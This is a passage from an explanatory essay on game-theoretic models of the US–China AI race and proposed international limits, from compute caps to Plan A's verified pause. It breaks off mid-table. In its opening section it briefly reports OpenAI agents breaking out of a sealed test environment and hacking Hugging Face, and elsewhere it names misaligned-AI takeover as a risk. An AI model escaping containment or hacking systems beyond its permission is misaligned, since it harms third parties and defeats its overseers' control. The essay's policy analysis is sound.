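# How states and companies would rank international limits on the AI race, and what models say about whether such limits hold

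## Racing, restraint and the kinds of agreement proposed

International limits on AI development are rules under which two or more states would slow, shape or stop work on the most capable AI systems. Most people who propose such limits fear that companies will build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every economically relevant field, before anyone knows how to control it. Some opponents think the danger is remote. Others accept the danger but object that a country that holds back alone gives the lead to one that doesn't. People on both sides of this second objection use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

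Racing means developing AI faster, or with less care, than a state or company would if its rivals held back too. This includes a company that would like to slow down but doesn't because its competitor won't, but not one that moves fast because it sees no danger. A regime is an agreed set of limits on AI development, together with its rules for checking compliance, responding to breaches and membership.

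The United States and China matter most. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an American-Chinese slowdown, said in July 2026 that the United States has all the leading AI companies and most of the world's computing power (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*). That makes the United States the leader, meaning the actor with the more capable AI programme, and China the follower. Each government depends on a few frontier companies (OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China), which have interests of their own. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* quotes a passage in which Kokotajlo's group expects strong opposition to its plan from the leading companies. Other states have things the two big ones need, such as TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan, large markets, sites for data centres or votes in international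 bodies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) still models a contest between only two states, because so few places have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent.

Observers disagree about how much time these actors have. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI systems will do all AI research and development by the end of 2028. He points out that the length of coding tasks AI systems can finish unaided has grown exponentially for years, and that the newest models exceed what the test suite used by METR, a research organisation, can measure. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The writer Timothy B. Lee, however, finds the premise implausible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the plan in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says that people who share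 Lee's view should oppose any such deal outright. His position is reasonable, because every regime below has drawbacks, and only a real and near danger would justify the more burdensome ones.

### Eight regimes

Roughly in order of how much they restrain, the candidates are:

1. No agreement. Each state and company sets its own pace.
2. An incident channel, with some exchange of information about accidents and dangers.
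3. Common safety standards, which each state enforces on its own companies.
4. Licensing, where only developers that follow the rules get advanced chips or access to a market.
5. Caps on the computing power that goes into AI research.
6. A verified pause: capability research halts, safety research may continue, and each side can check the other.
7. A joint project in place of rival national ones.
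8. A prohibition of superintelligence until there is good reason to think it safe.

The first of these covers several different policies. Mowshowitz lists three that the AI Futures Project presents alongside its own proposal. In Plan D the United States races, in Plan C it gives up some of its lead to be more cautious, and in Plan B it sabotages foreign projects to gain time. He thinks the world is mostly still on Plan D. None of the three binds a rival, so none involves inspections or an expiry date.

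An incident channel lets a government quickly tell a rival that an AI system is out of control, so that the rival doesn't mistake an accident for an attack. The United States announced such a channel with China in September 2026. These channels forbid nothing, depend on what each side chooses to report, and last as long as both sides want them.

The safety-case rule is a worked-out proposal for common standards. Third-party assessors estimate the risk that each company's work creates, and the government caps that risk. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan takes the rule from the AI Futures Project and reports that the Project's worked example puts the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent for development at full speed and at about 40 percent under the rule. Both figures are judgements, not measurements. The rule is domestic, with no built-in end, and it would become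 international if the United States adopted it and China then followed. Kokotajlo has come to prefer that sequence for regulation in general, with the United States starting at home and inviting China to match.

Licensing works where a few suppliers control something that every developer needs. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, notes that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. The United States and China would tell these firms to ship only to licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check that they did. American export controls are already a one-sided version of this. Kokotajlo would either enforce those controls properly or repeal them, because smuggling may leave the Chinese government itself unsure where its chips are, and then it can't prove that it is keeping a later agreement. Licensing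 stops working once developers can train dangerous systems on ordinary academic hardware, because they no longer need the restricted chips.

Caps go further because they bind licensed developers too. They apply to computing power, or compute (chips, data centres and electricity), because the other ingredients of AI are so easy to copy. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that compute is suited to limits because inspectors can find large clusters of chips, governments can deny chips to those who break the rules, and engineers can measure what the chips do. Kokotajlo proposes a modest cap. Frontier companies now put perhaps half of their compute into research and training, and a law could hold that share to 20 percent, leaving 80 percent for serving customers. National regulators would only have to check what kind of work a data centre is doing. He guesses that the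 cap would slow progress by a quarter or a half, but he offered the idea off the top of his head and gave no date for lifting it. Checking is harder between countries, though *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

Plan A, described below, is the fullest example of a verified pause. A joint project is harder to place on the scale because it doesn't stop development, yet each state must give up the programme it could have raced with. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a single project to build artificial general intelligence might restrain itself. The project would set risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, let both technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause, and keep assessing whether it is on course to control systems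 more intelligent than people. It would therefore do most of the checking itself and decide when a halt ends. Kokotajlo's group wants nearly the opposite, with many companies in many countries at about the same level, because it fears what one dominant project could do with its power.

The strictest regime has the largest public following. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, printed in full in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. It calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel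 laureates. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, contrasts the prohibition with the temporary pause that an open letter requested in 2023.

The Statement sets no date and names no inspector. Draft treaties do specify who would check compliance. Under *Article X* in If Anyone Builds It, an international agency would collect reports from member states, which would also use their own intelligence services to watch one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example agreement, which would stay in force until developers can build superintelligence safely. The paper acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would bear losses. It accepts these drawbacks on the grounds that racing is worse.

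### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a recommendation written as a year-by-year story in which the United States makes good decisions and every other country behaves as one would expect from its interests. The American economy in this scenario grows by about 85 percent a year in 2032–33, so Axios' summary of the message as slowing everything down (*First look*, 2026) is true only by comparison with what the project expects otherwise.

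In the story, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Each declares its compute. All new training runs stop for a time, while existing models continue to serve customers. After long negotiations, training resumes, but only in audited data centres and below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. The two countries pause development in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every profession. For five years the expert-level systems work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals the ones its makers intended. Development restarts in 2040, though the terms allow a longer pause if researchers haven't solved alignment by then.

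Under the plan, each government regulates its own companies, with no world regulator, and every party can see what the others are doing. Inspectors count chips and use sales records to find those already sold. Alexander reports an estimate that they could trace 98.5 percent. By the plan's calculation, a covert project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Companies publish the logs of their training centres, including the methods they use, but keep customers' conversations and the finished models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) private. Other countries with AI programmes or a part in the chip supply join over the first year or two.

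The oddest provision covers what happens if the agreement fails. Compute keeps growing while the agreement holds, so a later race would go faster than the one it stopped. The parties therefore arrange to destroy any compute they have added since signing if the agreement fails. Each holds a kill switch for the other's new chips, or builds its new data centres in a third country where the rival could seize them. In the scenario, American data centres are built in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

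Plan A would restart AI development after a pause, on the view that a treaty between these two powers can't last. Alexander cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which broke down in 2023 over Ukraine and expired in 2026. A longer pause would also give a hidden project more time. Plan A takes the alternative of a full shutdown, Plan S, seriously, and says that anyone who trusts the agreement to hold, and sees little safety benefit in more capable AI early on, should prefer it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does prefer Plan S. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, and values it mainly because leaders who follow it might see enough to switch. A commenter on the announcement objected that restrictions on large data centres do little if researchers find and publish a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware.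 The reply was that the plan does try to slow work on algorithms, though it doesn't restrict what researchers may tell each other.

The authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does. His median date for full automation of AI research is before the signing, so on his forecast the two governments would more likely than not be negotiating after the takeoff had begun. The story also assumes that the leading country would sign, which is the hardest part to explain. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is the less likely of the two to want a deal, because the side that is ahead will be tempted to think that things are going fine.

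### Payoffs, orderings and equilibria

Game theory has a small vocabulary for describing how players rank outcomes, such as whether Washington would prefer Plan A to a race. Roussel and colleagues introduce it with an example of two friends, here called Ana and Ben, and two coffee shops. Ana prefers the shop on the corner and Ben prefers the one at the station, but each would rather sit with the other than go to their favorite shop alone.

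Ana's preference ordering is then her ranking of the outcomes from best to worst: together at the corner, together at the station, alone at the corner, alone at the station. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player, as that player judges it. Ana's payoffs for these four outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and Ben's are the same with the shops swapped. Each cell below lists Ana's payoff first.

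| | Ben goes to the corner | Ben goes to the station |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana goes to the corner | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Ana goes to the station | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. This game has two, one with both players at the corner and one with both at the station. If both are at the corner, Ben would rather they were both at the station, but going there alone would lower his payoff from 2 to 1, so he stays. If both are at the station, Ana stays for the same reason. The table doesn't show which equilibrium they will reach.

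Neither friend has a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the other does, because Ana's best move depends on where Ben goes. Now suppose that both care more about coffee than company. Ana's ordering becomes: together at the corner, alone at the corner, together at the station, alone at the station. With the same four numbers she gets 3 rather than 0 by choosing the corner if Ben is there, and 2 rather than 1 if he isn't. The corner is now dominant for her and the station for Ben, and the only equilibrium has them drinking apart. The shops and the choices are what they were, and only the rankings have changed. (So far only the order of the numbers matters. Their size starts to matter when outcomes depend on chance, as they do with AI.)

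Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say that racing is dominant in this way. If China pauses, the United States gains by pressing on, and if China races, the United States can't risk stopping. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which pointed to the Alibaba chief executive's road map to superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. In a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, they reply that the critics have assumed a particular ranking of outcomes. If governments think a loss of control is bad enough compared with the prize for winning, pausing becomes each one's best choice. If they don't, the race follows as the critics say.

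## How an actor's ranking of regimes is built from its payoffs

To work out whether a government would rather race or sign, one has to put numbers on what it wants and what it expects to happen. Gan gives a formula for this in *Agreements Have a Clock*, and it is simple enough to work by hand. There are two countries, and each either pauses its work on more capable AI or advances it. The ingredients for each country are:

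- Y, the value of surviving at all, even under the rival's dominance. Gan sets it to 1.
- Z, the extra value of strategic control, meaning the dominant position that the most advanced AI would bring. He sets it to 4.
- The country's share of that control if both race or both pause. At first each has half.
- The cost, which is 0.8 for developing AI to the end and 0.2 for pausing.
- The probability of disaster, which is 0.1 if neither country advances, 0.2 if one does and 0.4 if both do.

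A disaster destroys Y and Z for both countries, and neither gets its money back. So a country's payoff is its chance of surviving times what it holds if it survives, minus its cost.

| What happens | Chance of surviving | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It advances, the rival waits | 0.8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
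| Both race | 0.6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits, the rival advances | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The first row is a breakout, a secret advance in breach of an agreement, in the case where the rival doesn't answer it.

Gan chose all of these inputs for illustration rather than estimating them, and he says that no evidence guides Y and Z. The example is still useful because anyone who disagrees with the result can point to the input they would change.

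For instance, joint restraint is worth 1.5 more than a joint race. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of that (0.3 × 3) and cheaper development for the other 0.6. The 0.6 is easier to dispute, because a government that expects AI to make the country rich during the race would not count a pause as a saving and would put the total gain at 0.9 or less.

### From payoffs to regimes

An unverified treaty to pause is worth no more than no treaty. If the rival complies, a country gets 3.2 by secretly advancing and 2.5 by complying. If the rival cheats, the country gets 1.0 by cheating too and 0.6 by complying. Both therefore cheat and get 1.0, though both would have preferred the 2.5 from both complying, a pattern called a prisoner's dilemma. The argument assumes a single round, so neither country worries about being trusted next time. Gan notes that repeated renewal could make agreement easier.

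A verified pause is worth 2.5 minus the country's monitoring cost, so the country prefers it to the race if that cost is below 1.5. In Gan's example, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating costs about 0.86 at the start of the pause, so the pause is worth about 1.64.

Gan doesn't give payoffs for milder regimes, but his formula can cover them if we invent a few more inputs. Suppose an incident channel cuts the risk when both countries race by five percentage points, and common safety standards cut it by ten if both sides keep them. Suppose a joint project carries the same risk as one country advancing alone, and the partners split the control and the cost.

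| Regime | Calculation | Payoff to each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5, less monitoring |
| Joint project | 0.8 × 3 − 0.4 | 2.0, less monitoring |
| Common standards | 0.7 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Incident channel | 0.65 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.15 |
| No agreement, or an unverified treaty | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pausing alone | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The order near the top could easily change. A joint project also needs monitoring, in case a partner runs a secret programme. If that monitoring also lowered the payoff by 0.86, the project would be worth 1.14, less than common standards.

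A lasting prohibition of superintelligence is harder to rank because its payoff depends on what Z means. If Z is a prize that only superintelligence can deliver, no country gets it under a prohibition. Even with the risk at zero, each country's payoff is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is worse than racing. If Z is a country's standing against its rival, a prohibition leaves that standing roughly as it is today, and the payoff is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, the best in the table. Two officials could therefore agree on every probability and still rank the prohibition differently.

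### A leader and a follower

Equal shares of control don't fit a race that has a leader. Gan also tries a share of 0.6 for the leader and 0.4 for the follower, which gives:

| | Breakout | Both pause | Both race | Waiting | Gain from cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader | 3.2 | 2.86 | 1.24 | 0.6 | 1.62 |
| Follower | 3.2 | 2.14 | 0.76 | 0.6 | 1.38 |

A successful breakout gives either country full control, which is worth 3.2. The leader already expects most of the control, so cheating adds only 0.34 to its payoff from a pause, compared with 1.06 for the follower. The follower is therefore more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring.

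This seems to contradict Kokotajlo's view that the United States, as leader, is the less likely of the two to want a deal. The difference comes from Gan's assumption that each country has the same share of control under a pause as in a race. Suppose instead that the leader expects 0.8 of the control if both race, but that a pause would let the follower catch up. The leader then gets 2.5 from a pause and 1.72 from a race, a gain of 0.78 from pausing, while the follower gains 2.22. So an American official who believes that the lead is large, and that an agreement would waste it, has a reason to hold out even if they agree with Gan about all the risks.

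### Relative gains, time and beliefs

The formula already includes rivalry, since one country's share of control is the other's loss. A government may also mind its rival's gains because a stronger rival is a threat later. Scholars of international relations call this a concern for relative gains, as opposed to the absolute gains that a country would value if it had no rival.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, define a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ, the rivalry coefficient, can be any positive number. A country that pauses alone therefore always loses security, and they conclude that rivals will cut alignment work to the minimum. Their security measure includes only capability, which makes it unsurprising that the countries race. They leave out the danger of misalignment on the grounds that defeat is immediate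 and misalignment lies in the future.

Gan's payoffs do include disaster, so the coefficient is worth applying to them. In the equal-share example, subtracting half of the rival's payoff from each country's own (ψ = 0.5) lowers the payoff from joint restraint from 2.5 to 1.25 and from a joint race from 1.0 to 0.5, which halves the gain from cooperating to 0.75. It also raises the extra reward for a breakout from 0.7 to 1.65. At ψ = 1, a government resents its rival's survival as much as it values its own. The gain from cooperating is then zero, because the two countries' equal payoffs cancel out, and the government has no reason to pay for inspectors.

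Discounting, the practice of counting later benefits for less, has only a modest effect here. Suppose the benefits of Gan's 36-month pause arrive three years later than those of a race. At 3 percent a year, the rate he uses for companies, the pause's value falls from 2.5 to about 2.27. The government would have to discount the future by about 24 percent a year for the race to look as good. No treasury uses a rate that high, but a politician facing an election in two years might act as if they did.

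Beliefs about risk make a much bigger difference. As Roussel and colleagues point out, states act on the danger they perceive. A government that sees no danger would value joint restraint at 2.8 and a joint race at 2.2, only because restraint saves development costs. If it also thinks that AI will cover its own development costs, it gains nothing from a pause. At the other extreme, Gan's simulation of the race gives an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 2.3 percent if they pause together for 36 months. With those figures, the race is worth −0.2 and the pause 2.73.

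The current American government seems closer to the first case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing global AI dominance and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. In Gan's terms, the administration has a high Z and low probabilities of disaster.

Several researchers think that governments with such a ranking are mistaken about their own interests. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from assumptions that a supporter of racing would share, namely that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. They argue that these same assumptions make a race dangerous, because it raises the chance of great-power war and of losing control of the AI, and undermines liberal democracy. In Gan's formula,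 the first two effects would raise the probability of disaster, and the third would lower the value of winning, since the winner might be left with a political system it did not want. In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that cooperation may become possible once the payoffs include risks that build up over time.

An actor also needs a belief about its rival's ranking, and acting on that belief can make it true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is generally not worth it even for a selfish country. One objection is that if the rival is racing anyway, most of the danger exists whatever the country does. They answer that no actor is certain to race. In mid-2025 they saw little government investment in the most advanced systems and no good evidence that China was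 racing, and they warned that a country that assumes its rival is racing may provoke the race it fears.

### What a company counts

A company has fewer things at stake than a state. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates an AI company's payoff by multiplying the chance that no company causes a catastrophe, a discount for finishing later, and the company's commercial stake. That stake is the value of the business plus the prize for winning commercial leadership, weighted by the company's odds of winning it. In the baseline, the prize is worth three times as much as the business.

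When three companies are level, each has a one-third chance of the prize, so its stake is 1 + 3 × ⅓ = 2. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance, which raises its stake by nearly a third, to about 2.65. Finishing a year earlier also reduces discounting, but only by about 3 percent, so in this model a company hurries mostly to take market share from the others.

A catastrophe lowers the company's payoff only through the loss of its own stake. The payoff excludes losses to everyone else and benefits to customers. A company and its government could therefore agree on the probability of disaster and still disagree about how much delay it justifies.

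Gan leaves out what companies earn from customers along the way, which matters because a company with good profits today has those profits to protect. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, include such earnings in a model of two firms. The firms race when these earnings are low, but when they are high enough, the only equilibrium within the class they study is for the firms to hold back.

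Liability can make a firm count other people's losses as its own. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm's profit is its revenue minus what it pays for computing power, for checking its AI systems' work, and for whatever part of the unchecked risk the law charges to it. As that charge approaches zero, firms cut checking to the minimum. Higher liability makes checking worth paying for, but liability works best for ordinary accidents. A company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no court to order payment.

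A company can also fail without any catastrophe, if it falls behind and investors lose interest, a risk most states don't face. That risk gives a company a reason to resist a limit that applies only to itself and to accept the same limit when it binds every competitor. It may even welcome a licensing rule that keeps newcomers out, whether or not the rule makes anyone safer.

### States that disagree with themselves

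So far each country has had a single ranking, but people within a government want different things. Roussel and colleagues also treat states as single actors, and they list this as a limit of their model. In the United States, the ruling party competes to keep power, with a presidential election every four years, and its best short-term move may go against the country's long-term interest.

The trouble goes deeper than short-sightedness, as the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in the eighteenth century. A group can lack a consistent ranking even if every member has one. Suppose that three factions of equal weight decide a country's AI policy:

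| Faction | First choice | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security officials | Race | Verified pause | Common standards |
| Safety-minded legislators | Verified pause | Common standards | Race |
| Allies of industry | Common standards | Race | Verified pause |

Two of the three prefer racing to a pause, two prefer a pause to common standards, and two prefer common standards to racing. The majority's preferences are circular, so no set of payoffs can represent them. The country's choice will depend on who decides which options come to a vote, and in what order.

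This is a serious objection to claims about what "the United States" prefers, but a weaker one to the method itself. If one person or office has the final say, the formula can describe that person's or office's payoffs. A president who leaves office before most of the danger arrives might count only a quarter of each risk, which would cut the gain from a joint pause in Gan's example from 1.5 to about 0.83. The model is least useful where several bodies each have a veto, as when a president signs a treaty that the Senate must approve, since each then needs its own ranking.

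### A number for extinction

The other doubtful step is to give human extinction a finite payoff. In Gan's formula, extinction is worth 0 before costs, living under the rival's control is worth 1, and having control is worth 5. A government with those values would be indifferent between submitting to its rival and a gamble with a 20 percent chance of control and an 80 percent chance of extinction, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. It is hard to believe that any government has those values. They make defeat almost as bad as extinction, which is a strong assumption in favour of racing.

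Roussel and colleagues allow disaster to be worse than defeat. On their scale a safe win is worth 1, total defeat is worth 0, and losing control of superintelligence is worth −C, where C can be any size. They put the risk of disaster at 15 percent when the winner has raced. The case for racing is strongest for a state that is sure to win if it races and sure to suffer total defeat if it doesn't. Racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C to this state, so it should race only if C is below about 5.7, meaning that disaster is less than about 5.7 times as bad as a safe win is good.

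The formula needs a finite loss for extinction. If the loss were infinite, on the grounds that extinction also takes away every future generation, joint restraint would be infinitely bad too, because it carries a 10 percent risk in Gan's example, and the formula could no longer rank it above the race. Another option is a rule that governments minimise the probability of extinction first and consider everything else afterwards. States that keep nuclear weapons plainly don't follow such a rule, since it would require them to accept any defeat, however terrible, to reduce the risk by one in a billion.

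The case for restraint doesn't require Y to be infinite. If Y rises from 1 to 8 in Gan's example and nothing else changes, a breakout and joint restraint are both worth 8.8. The government then gains nothing by cheating, even though it would still accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to gain control rather than submit to its rival.

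## Which game the race is: prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, chicken or harmony

The game a country is playing depends on whether it would race if its rival held back and whether it would race if its rival raced. In Gan's example, the country would race in both cases, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

| Game | Races if the rival holds back? | Races if the rival races? | Order from best to worst |
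| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | Breakout, both pause, both race, waiting |
| Stag hunt | No | Yes | Both pause, breakout, both race, waiting |
| Chicken | Yes | No | Breakout, both pause, waiting, both race |
| Harmony | No | No | Both pause, breakout, waiting, both race |

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can bring down a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. The one who swerves loses face, but a crash is worse for both.

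Gan's formula can produce all four games, and only the risks of disaster have to change:

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Breakout | Both pause | Both race | Waiting | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Stag hunt |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Chicken |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Harmony |

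Only the first row is from Gan. The other three apply his formula to hypothetical risks. If his other values stay the same, a breakout is no longer worthwhile once the risk of disaster from racing alone reaches 34 percent, and joining a race is no longer worthwhile once the joint risk passes about 53 percent.

In the stag hunt row, the risk is 0.4 whether one country races or two, so a second racer adds no danger. The game is chicken or harmony only if the second racer adds a lot. So two people who agree that AI is very dangerous can still disagree about which game the race is, if one thinks the danger comes from whoever finishes first and the other thinks it comes from everyone in the race.

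A fifth possibility is deadlock, where a country prefers a joint race to a joint pause, so no treaty to pause can help.

### The case for racing

People who say that the race is a prisoner's dilemma rely on four premises: winning is decisive, a country that holds back alone lets its rival win, the risk of disaster isn't large enough to outweigh this, and neither side can be sure that the other would keep an agreement. The best-known version of the argument is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

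#### Winning is decisive

Aschenbrenner expects states with superintelligence to completely dominate states without it. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and say it would require a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual one or attack the project before it finished. The AI would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other.

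A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to strike first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without running this risk. The rival might not have noticed what is at stake, but then there is no race. It might not know how far the leader's project has got, but a project of that size is hard to hide. Or it might think it can still win, which means it is close behind and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

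In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. If AI progresses through many levels, an army with level-30 AI might crush one with level-15 AI, even though no level gives a decisive advantage over the one just below it. The winner would then need a long lead, which is hard to keep. AI companies' security in 2025 was at about level two or three on a five-level scale whose top level stops the best-resourced state hackers, so a rival could steal the finished model. A rival that was falling behind could also sabotage data centres.

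They admit this isn't conclusive. AI might improve security too, and AI that speeds up its own development could lengthen a lead very quickly. They reply to the second point that humans are also most likely to lose control during such rapid self-improvement, and if that happens, nobody has the advantage.

In Gan's example, lowering the value of strategic control changes the game even if nobody's estimate of the danger changes. At the original value of 4, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Below about 2.7, a country would rather wait than join a race, which makes the game chicken. Below 2, the country would also rather keep a joint pause than break it, which makes the game harmony.

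#### Restraint hands over the win

Hunter Ash defended racing in a 2026 tweet, which the August 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length. He wrote that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. He argued that a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

The post's author, who teaches philosophy, replies that a country won't race against a restrained rival if it would probably lose control of its own AI and be destroyed by it, just as a nuclear power won't attack another that would hit back. On this view, both situations are stag hunts. The reply is right about the racer's incentives, but if the racer does keep control of its AI, the country that waited still faces the outcome Ash describes.

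Aschenbrenner also wants a lead because a country that is well ahead can "cash in" part of it to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment, and can then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that this plan works only if China does not attack before the United States succeeds, and then gives in (or can be disarmed without unacceptable losses). The American government must also want to use its lead for safety. A lead does give a country more time, as Aschenbrenner says, but the time is useful only if its government is willing to slow down.

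#### The danger is worth running

Ash thinks that the case for deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 percent. The post shows where such a number comes from. Let W be the value of winning the race with an AI that its makers control, −W the value of losing to such an AI, −D the value of doom, and q the probability that the winner loses control. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone gets 0. Racing against a restrained rival is worth

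(1 − q)W − qD,

which is below 0 when q is greater than W/(W + D). If doom is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent, close to Ash's figure. If doom is nine times as bad, it is 10 percent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability at 10 percent or more, so the post concludes that a deal with China is feasible by the AI companies' own estimates.

That conclusion doesn't follow yet, because it also depends on D/W, which nobody has measured. One commenter pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing has a very large personal W. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that once both governments take AI seriously enough to fear it, they will also see that military and economic predominance is at stake. If D and W rise in proportion, the threshold doesn't move.

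The post assumes that the first superintelligence settles everything, so joining a race adds no danger and a country should always race if its rival does. Under this assumption, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. The author concedes that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, the game would be harmony in the upper range of probabilities.

Solving alignment prevents only the first of the five catastrophes that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a race makes more likely: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, preventive war, a chain of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines.

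If a race doubles the speed of development, alignment researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaces it. This weakens the argument, made by supporters of racing, that a slower race would slow alignment too because researchers need the most advanced systems, both to study and to help with the work. A good deal of safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use to a country that can't risk stopping when a system fails one.

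In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of artificial general intelligence could strengthen strategic stability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites her, among others, for the idea that AI could prevent wars that start from misjudgement. If that effect were large, it would lower the risk of a race in every row of the table above and move the game back towards a prisoner's dilemma.

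#### Nobody can be sure of compliance

Aschenbrenner calls an agreement unstable because breakout is too easy. Katzke and Futerman reply that he assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country takes any chance to cheat. In a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, a country cheats only if it thinks the other side is cheating. Verification can therefore be imperfect, as long as it makes each side confident enough that the other is complying.

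In the stag hunt version of Gan's example, if the country holds back while its rival races, it loses 0.6 (1.0 − 0.4) compared with racing too. If it races against a rival that would have kept the deal, it loses 0.3 (2.5 − 2.2) compared with holding back. The first loss is twice as large, so the country should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back too.

Katzke and Futerman think the required confidence is much lower, because joint restraint is so much better than a race. They illustrate the stag hunt with payoffs of 10 each for joint restraint and 1 each for a joint race. If only one country races, one gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their table gives the 2 to the country that waits, which looks like a mistake, because restraint would then be best whatever the other country did. If the 2 goes to the racer instead, restraint is the better choice for a country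 that sees more than a one-in-nine chance of the other holding back too.

Elsewhere in the same paper, though, they imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. The government counts Chinese superintelligence as a disaster whether or not China controls it, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build. Including war and the danger to democracy, which the example leaves out, would lower that threshold, but the example shows that a stag hunt can still require very good verification.

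In the post's formula, how bad it is to lose doesn't affect whether the game is a stag hunt, because a country that pauses together with its rival doesn't lose. It does affect how sure a country must be that its rival will pause for pausing to be the better choice. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the risk of doom is 20 percent, the country must be 44 percent sure. If losing is also three times as bad as winning is good, it must be 62 percent sure.

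### From one game to another

*Against racing to AGI* turns its objections into payoffs step by step, starting from the game that supporters of racing have in mind:

| | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that winning is decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
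| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

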